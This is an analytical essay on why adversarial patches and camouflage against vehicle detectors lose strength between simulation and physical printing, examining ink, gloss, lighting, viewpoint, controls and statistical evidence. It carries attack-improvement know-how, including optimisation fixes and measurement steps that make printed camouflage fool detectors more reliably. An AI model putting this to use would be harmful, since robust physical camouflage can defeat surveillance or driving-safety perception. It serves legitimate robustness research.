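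On the street, light had a fairly small effect. The roof patch lowered the stationary grey car's score by about 75% in both sun and shade, and the white car's score by about 72% in the sun and 80% in the shade.

The results were worse from the greater height. In the car park, again in the sun, the fall was 49% for the grey car and 25% for the white one. This fits the idea that distance weakens a printed pattern, but the patch, the site and the camera position had also changed. The digital test also used images taken from 60 m, and the car-park patch was the stronger of the two in that test. So distance alone, as the digital images represented it, did not predict the loss.

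The two scores are not strictly comparable because the digital score averages the change for each car in matched images, while the physical score compares average scores from separate videos. Du and colleagues also did not film cars with random patterns. A random pattern lowered the score by 51% in the digital car-park test, so the smaller physical effects might have little to do with the optimised design.

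*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* takes its physical results from Du and colleagues, so they are not a second confirmation. The scores and the numbers of video frames are identical, and its table cites their paper. Shrestha and colleagues cite it alongside Hartnett and colleagues as one of two independent studies that make a real gap more plausible. Du and colleagues, however, concluded that printed patches were a realistic threat.

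### Viewpoint is already part of the simulation

The main objection to this view is that a renderer can simulate distance and angle far more easily than gloss or ink. If a pattern fails from 60 m in both the renderings and the photographs, distance explains why the attack is weak, but the attack hasn't lost strength between rendering and fabrication. Viewpoint can cause such a loss only when the simulated range of viewpoints differs from the real one, or when the renderer simulates part of that range badly.

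Shrestha and colleagues' altitude results show how large an apparent gap could result from simulating the wrong range of altitudes. Suppose half of the simulated images came from the lowest altitudes, with 69.1% success, and half from the highest, with 3.6%, for an average of about 36%. If all the photographs came from the highest altitudes and the success rate there was again 3.6%, the apparent gap would be 33 percentage points, even if the printing and lighting matched the simulation exactly. Hartnett and colleagues' 40-fold error in scale is a real example of such a mismatch.

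Attackers can also optimise better over distance and angle. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* describes two weaknesses of the usual method. A distant car fills few image pixels, so each rendering uses only scattered points of the texture and leaves the points between them unchanged. Different views can also produce opposite changes to the same part of the texture, which cancel out. The new method copies each change to nearby points and removes the overlap between changes from different views, giving priority to the views where the attack is doing worst. In simulation, these steps together cut YOLOv3's AP from 11.8% to 2.2%.

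The choice of detector also affects a pattern's strength. In simulation, the new pattern left AP at 2.2% for YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, but at 22.7% for YOLOX and 28.3% for PVT, a transformer-based model. Because these differences already appear in simulation, they are not part of the fabrication gap.

The detector still matters despite this reply, because the same printing errors can weaken an attack on one model much more than on another. This appeared to happen with Huang, Dong and colleagues' 3D-printed objects.

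Viewpoint can also change how much a printing error matters. At low altitude, a strong pattern may push the detector's confidence so far below its threshold that a dull red or a faint highlight makes no difference. At high altitude, the same pattern may barely succeed, so a small printing error is enough to make it fail. Glare also increases in oblique views. A renderer with only matte surfaces would show the pattern shrinking as the camera tilts but not the glare, so some of the loss in oblique photographs may come from gloss.

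## How the gap is measured and what would separate its causes

Advocates of all four views accept that ink, gloss, light and viewpoint can each weaken a pattern. They disagree about which mismatch between renderings and photographs weakens it most. A printed colour chart is an attacker's most useful tool if that mismatch is colour, but it hardly matters if the mismatch is viewpoint.

The possible causes of the gap suggest different ways to use a fixed amount of effort. In one working day, an attacker could measure samples of the film or let the optimiser run over wider random distortions. Published experiments rarely compare the two for the same effort. Jan and colleagues needed 200 pairs of training images for their learned printer simulation, and their results don't show how much they would have gained by putting the same effort into wider distortions.

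Researchers also dispute whether scale models predict what happens on full-size objects. An object's length in an image, in pixels, is fL/d, where L is its real length, d is its distance and f is the camera's focal length in pixels. A 1:24 model car photographed from 1/24 of the distance therefore fills as many pixels as the real car. Shrestha and colleagues use this argument to justify photographing die-cast models, but accept that it does not cover materials, surface finish, haze or the movement of a drone. The same print blur also does more damage on a smaller object, so a 0.5 mm blur on a 1:24 model is as harmful as a 12 mm blur on the car.

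The vision model may also respond differently to a toy. In simulation, SegFormer-B0 outlined the plain vehicle well enough for an attack test in 1,800 of 2,534 images. It did so in only 5 of Shrestha and colleagues' 24 photographs of plain die-cast models, although the detector found the vehicle in 23. Scale models have also been an unreliable guide so far to how well a pattern works on a full-size car. The pattern raised RT-DETR's miss rate much less on the wrapped Peugeot than on a scale model, but raised YOLOv5's more.

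### Why the two scores are hard to compare

The fabrication gap is the difference between two numbers that often come from very different tests. The table compares the two tests that Lou and colleagues ran on R-PGA, their relighting method.

| | Simulation | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Images per pattern | 4,320 | about 1,200 |
| Camera elevation | 0° to 90°, in steps of 10° | 30° and 60° |
| Distance from a full-size car | 5 to 20 m | equivalent to about 5 to 12 m |
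| Conditions | six, including fog and darkness | strong, normal and low light |
| YOLOv3's AP on the plain car | 0.525 | 0.913 |
| YOLOv3's AP with R-PGA's pattern | 0.023 | 0.284 |

The plain car's AP differs so much between simulation and photographs that it is unclear whether the pattern became stronger or weaker after printing. The pattern lowered AP by 0.502 in simulation and by 0.629 in photographs, but as a share of the plain car's AP, the reduction shrank from 96% to 69%. The relative figure is more informative here because the simulated reduction could not have exceeded 0.525, the plain car's AP in simulation. However, it is also flawed, because a detector that already performs poorly is easier to defeat.

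One remedy is to count only the vehicles that the detector finds without the pattern. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) does this in photographs of a full-size Audi. It attacks systems that combine images from several cameras into a top-down map of the road. Because these systems performed much worse on simulated images than in their published results, the researchers fine-tuned them on 500 simulated samples. If the photographs were then tested on the original systems instead of the fine-tuned ones, the simulated and photographed success rates describe different models.

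The choice of viewpoints can even make the gap negative, so that an attack works better in photographs than in simulation. *RAUCA* (2024), which presents an attack that accounts for weather and light, reports this for nearly every pattern it tested and suggests that the photographed viewpoints were probably easier to attack. *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), which presents the successor attack, RAUCA-E2E, describes 4,032 photographs of seven 1:12 scale model cars, 576 of each, taken from 5 and 10 cm away. Those distances correspond to 0.6 and 1.2 m from a real car, much closer than in any photograph from the R-PGA test.

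Scores for the same method can differ even within one simulator. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* reports that its method, GCAC, cut YOLOv3's AP to 0.022 in CARLA. Lou and colleagues also tested GCAC in CARLA and measured an AP of 0.121. Their test included fog, darkness and elevations up to 90°, while the original stopped at 60°. The difference of about 0.10 arose without any fabrication, and it is larger than many of the improvements that papers in this field report.

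### What any added object does

The table compares detector results for the optimised decals and a size-matched control in the first run of Shrestha and colleagues' simulated comparison. The control was the unoptimised cargo marking that the decals had to resemble.

| Detector | Success, measured colours | Success, control | Control's share | Control's share, screen colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
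| FCOS | 5.3% | 4.9% | 92% | 72% |
| YOLOv8n | 4.1% | 3.7% | 90% | 59% |
| RetinaNet | 5.1% | 3.4% | 67% | 64% |
| Faster R-CNN | 2.9% | 1.1% | 38% | 34% |

Shrestha and colleagues write that between one half and nine tenths of the raw success came from adding an object. That range fits three of the detectors, but for Faster R-CNN the share was only a little over a third. A reader who saw only the raw 5.3% for FCOS would credit the optimiser with a result that an ordinary marking nearly matches.

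The choice of control also affects how much of the decal's success is attributed to optimisation. On SegFormer-B0, the measured-colour decal succeeded in 12.7% of cases, the cargo marking in 0.1%, and a plain grey square of the same size in 8.2%. The optimised decal therefore gained 12.6 points over the cargo marking but only 4.5 over the square.

The marking may be a weak control because it helps the model recognise a truck. On the box truck, the marking improved the model's outline of the vehicle in 98% of images, and its average improvement was almost twice the grey square's. Results are harder to misread if a study subtracts each control's rate separately and reports both differences. Subtracting the marking's rate shows what optimisation added to that design, and subtracting the square's rate shows what the decal achieved beyond covering part of the roof.

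Measuring the gap requires photographing the control as well as rendering it. In an invented example, a pattern succeeds in 40% of renderings and 35% of photographs, while the control succeeds in 10% and 25%. The raw gap is 5 points, but after subtracting the control's rates, the pattern's own effect falls from 30 points to 10, a gap of 20. Shrestha and colleagues photographed each vehicle plain and with the optimised decal, but not with an unoptimised decal.

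### Twenty-one failures

The researchers took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair from a single pose. They had planned to find the camera's position from a printed frame of markers, but someone had reassembled the frame incorrectly, so they estimated the distance from the vehicle's known length. In 21 pairs, the equivalent altitude fell within the simulated range. The detector found the vehicle in all 21, both with and without the decal.

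If the true success rate is p and the pairs are independent, the chance of 21 failures is (1 − p)²¹. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is exactly 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

Shrestha and colleagues compare this with a simulated rate of 0.121, which is just below the bound. At that rate, 21 independent pairs would all fail about 7% of the time, so the result is somewhat surprising but does not establish a gap.

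However, the 21 pairs come from only seven poses. Two photographs from the same pose under different lamps show the same side of the vehicle at the same size, so they may well succeed or fail together. If the three pairs from each pose always agree, there are only seven independent results, and the bound rises to

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.35.

The appropriate bound is between 0.133 and 0.35, depending on how often a change in lighting alters the outcome. Shrestha and colleagues treat the seven poses as the independent units when they analyse the detector's confidence, but not when they calculate the bound.

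In that analysis, most of the average fall in confidence came from one pose. The average fall was 0.024, with a 95% interval of 0.001 to 0.067, which would normally count as evidence of a small effect. But confidence fell by 0.150 in one pose and by no more than 0.011 in each of the other six. Shrestha and colleagues call the result an anomaly.

Adding back the two usable pairs from the closest camera position, one of which succeeded, gives 1 success in 23. This raises the upper bound to about 0.19, even if all the pairs are independent.

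It is also unclear whether 0.121 is the right number to compare against. It isn't in any of the paper's results tables, and no detector's simulated success rate exceeded 0.11 at any angle. For RetinaNet, the detector shown with the photographs, the rate was 5.1% across all simulated views. If that were the true rate, 21 independent pairs would all fail about a third of the time.

Shrestha and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a rate of 0.121 from zero would take on the order of 100 usable pairs. A partial loss is harder to detect. A one-sided test at the 5% level would need about 150 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 12% to 6%.

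### A hundred photographs of one turtle

Athalye and colleagues had more photographs and much higher success rates, so their results are less sensitive to chance. If the 100 photographs of each object were independent, the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate intervals for proportions, would give these 95% intervals:

| Object | Successes in 100 | Interval if all 100 are independent | Interval if they are worth 25 independent photographs |
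|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82 | 73% to 88% | 63% to 92% |
| Baseball | 59 | 49% to 68% | 40% to 76% |

The last column is illustrative, because nobody has estimated how much the photographs overlap. Neighbouring views of one turtle show mostly the same patch of shell under the same lamp, so a second photograph often adds little information. With 100 independent photographs, the turtle clearly did better than the baseball, but with the equivalent of 25, the intervals overlap and the evidence for a difference is weaker.

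Neither column accounts for how the photographers chose the views. Athalye and colleagues walked around the objects and moved them up and down, and they avoid calling the viewpoints random because they did not draw them from a defined distribution. Photographing the turtle mostly from the side could give a different rate from photographing it mostly from above.

More photographs of the same turtle would also provide little information about other adversarial objects, because success rates varied widely across the 200 simulated textures. Estimating the typical loss from fabrication therefore requires many printed objects, and ten photographs each of twenty objects would usually be more informative than 100 each of two.

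### When the ranking changes

Researchers often use simulation to pick the strongest of several attacks. This could work even if simulation overstated every attack's strength, provided fabrication weakened them all by similar amounts. Lou and colleagues tested six methods both in simulation and in photographs, which allows a rough check. One of them, GRAC, models how light interacts with the surface and reweights the gradients. The table gives YOLOv3's AP, so lower values mean stronger attacks.

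| Method | Simulation | Photographs, average of three lights | Photographs, normal light only |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-PGA | 0.023 | 0.284 | 0.185 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.112 | 0.345 | 0.221 |
| GCAC | 0.121 | 0.562 | 0.235 |
| GRAC | 0.152 | 0.627 | 0.450 |
| ACTIVE | 0.193 | 0.328 | 0.243 |
| DTA | 0.346 | 0.833 | 0.804 |

GCAC beat ACTIVE in simulation (0.121 to 0.193, where lower is better) but lost clearly in photographs (0.562 to 0.328). ACTIVE rose from fifth of the six methods in simulation to second in photographs. Of the 15 pairs of methods, 12 kept the same order, and all three reversals involved ACTIVE.

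In normal light, 14 of the 15 pairs kept their order and GCAC was still slightly ahead of ACTIVE, so the reversal between those two came from the photographs in strong and low light. The simulated test also included darkness and bright noon sun. Either CARLA's versions of these conditions differ from the real ones in some important way, or averaging hid their effect.

A method's advantage in simulation may not carry over to physical tests. GCAC led ACTIVE by 0.073 in simulation, but that lead did not hold in the physical test. When Lou and colleagues removed parts of R-PGA one at a time, YOLOv3's simulated AP changed by between 0.042 and 0.060, but they did not photograph the resulting patterns. The palette experiments also rely on simulated scores. Large differences seem more reliable, since R-PGA was the strongest and DTA the weakest in both simulation and the physical test.

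The different test sets limit this inference. The photographs came from only two elevations, and ACTIVE may do better from those angles than from directly overhead or at ground level. If so, simulation would have ranked the methods correctly with the camera in the same positions. Lou and colleagues could check this without printing anything, by scoring the six patterns on renderings from 30° and 60° alone. Each printed pattern also appeared on only one model car, so one badly applied set of stickers could change the order. Another table in the paper assigns several of the same simulated scores to different methods, though GCAC beats ACTIVE in that table too.

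The best position for a patch may also change. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, patches around the car worked best in digital tests, while a patch on the roof worked best in physical ones. The digital score is an average reduction and the physical score is a ratio of scores, so the change in ranking is more meaningful than any difference between the two numbers.

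Zhang and colleagues' depth-sensor study tested rankings under much better control. It compared nine trained models on real scenes and on simulated copies with the objects in the same positions. For everyday objects, the correlation between real and simulated accuracy was 0.96 with the full simulator and 0.93 with a simpler renderer. With depth maps that contained none of the sensor's errors, it was −0.69, so models that were more accurate on real scenes tended to score lower in simulation.

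Models trained on images from their simpler renderer also scored higher on that renderer's images than on real depth maps. An attack optimised on CARLA images and then tested in CARLA may have the same advantage.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

In a better experiment, the experimenter would first list the camera poses, then photograph the adversarial object, a plain copy and a copy with an unoptimised pattern from each one. They would also take a panoramic photograph from the object's position to record the light that reaches it.

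The experimenter then builds a digital twin, a 3D model of the same object in the same scene, and renders it from the same poses. The first renderings use the assumptions common in attack papers, and later ones replace those assumptions with measurements.

| Usual assumption | Measured replacement |
|---|---|
| The print has the colours in the texture file | Colours from several charts printed on the same material |
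| The surface is matte | A BRDF fitted to photographs from several angles |
| Light leaves the surface where it entered | Blur measured across a printed edge |
| The light comes from a generic simulated scene | The panoramic record of the real light |

Four replacements that can each be on or off give 16 sets of renderings, all with the same texture file and vision model. If the success rate with all four on matches the rate in the photographs, the four causes together can explain the loss. Any remaining gap points to another cause, such as the camera's processing or film that stretched during application.

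The experimenter should compare each photograph with the rendering of the same pose, as well as comparing averages. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the attack succeeds in 100 of 200 photographs and 100 of 200 renderings, but only 50 of those successes come from the same poses. The averages match, yet the simulation is no better than a coin toss at predicting which photographs will fool the model. Pairing by pose also removes the differences in viewpoint and background that confound most existing comparisons.

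These renderings would explain the loss for one pattern, but would not show how much of it an attacker could avoid. To find out, the experimenter would have to optimise new patterns, some with measured values and others with wide random ranges, and print them all. Both approaches would need the same total time, including the time spent measuring. The experimenter would also have to repeat the work with several printers and vision models, because the apparent loss for one group of 3D-printed objects ranged from 1 to 31 points across classifiers.

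### Why the order of the corrections matters

When measurements are added one by one, each fall in success can be attributed to the latest addition only if the effects are independent. The following invented results show what can happen with two causes.

| Measured values in the renderer | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Neither | 80% |
| Colour only | 70% |
| Gloss only | 75% |
| Colour and gloss | 45% |

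If the experimenter adds colour first, colour seems to account for 10 points of the loss and gloss for 25. In the opposite order, gloss seems to account for 5 points and colour for 30. The total loss is 35 points either way, but the apparent main cause changes from gloss to colour.

A detector's threshold can create this pattern. Suppose the attack holds the detector's confidence 0.15 below the threshold in one image. Duller ink raises the confidence by 0.10, and a highlight raises it by another 0.10. The detector finds the car only when both changes are present, so an experimenter who adds them one at a time will attribute the attack's entire failure to the second.

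One solution is to average each cause's share over every possible order. In the example, this gives colour 20 points and gloss 15. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. Four causes have 24 possible orders, but the 16 sets of renderings contain all the results needed.

The average divides the loss fairly, but it doesn't predict how much a single improvement would help. A real print has both errors, and the attack succeeds 45% of the time. Perfect ink would raise success to 75%, a gain of 30 points, and a perfectly matte surface would raise it to 70%, a gain of 25. These gains add up to 55 points, more than the 35 lost, because removing either error prevents the failures that require both. The experimenter should therefore publish all 16 success rates as well as the averages.

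### Studies that have done part of this

Zhang and colleagues' study comes closest to this design. They used a live overlay of rendered and camera images to match real objects to 24 simulated scenes, and varied the materials, the rendering quality and the sensor noise in separate tests.

The noise test hints at how accurate a measurement has to be. The real sensor's noise was estimated from repeated photographs of unchanging scenes and multiplied by different amounts in the simulator, and pose-estimation methods were trained on the results. For SegICP, the share of real objects located to within 10° and 10 mm was 63.3% without noise, 65.4% at the measured level, 62.7% at three times that level and 21.6% at ten times. A rough estimate of the noise would therefore have worked nearly as well as an exact one, but a tenfold overestimate would have made the method much less accurate. Each training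 run used a single noise level, so the test does not show how well a random mixture of levels would have worked.

Zhang and colleagues also trained YOLOv3 to find objects in ordinary colour photographs. Its mean AP was 0.839 after training on images from a simple renderer and 0.941 after training on images from one that traced light through the scene. Better rendering helped the detector, but this does not show how much it would help an attacker, who can change only a surface pattern. They did not test every combination of materials, rendering and noise, so their results cannot reveal interactions like the one in the invented table.

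For attacks on vehicles, researchers have proposed more of this work than they have carried out. Liu, Wang and colleagues plan to reproduce their test site in the renderer, which would supply the lighting measurements. Fang and colleagues intend to photograph real vehicles from many angles to model shading and materials more accurately.

*REVAMP* (Hull, Wang and Chau, 2023) provides open-source software for the rendering half. It traces light through a scene and can compute gradients for the texture. The user specifies the scene, object, vision model and render settings in a configuration file, so it is easy to change one assumption while holding the others fixed. The paper demonstrates the tool on scenes including a mailbox in a city street, but reports no photographs of a manufactured object.
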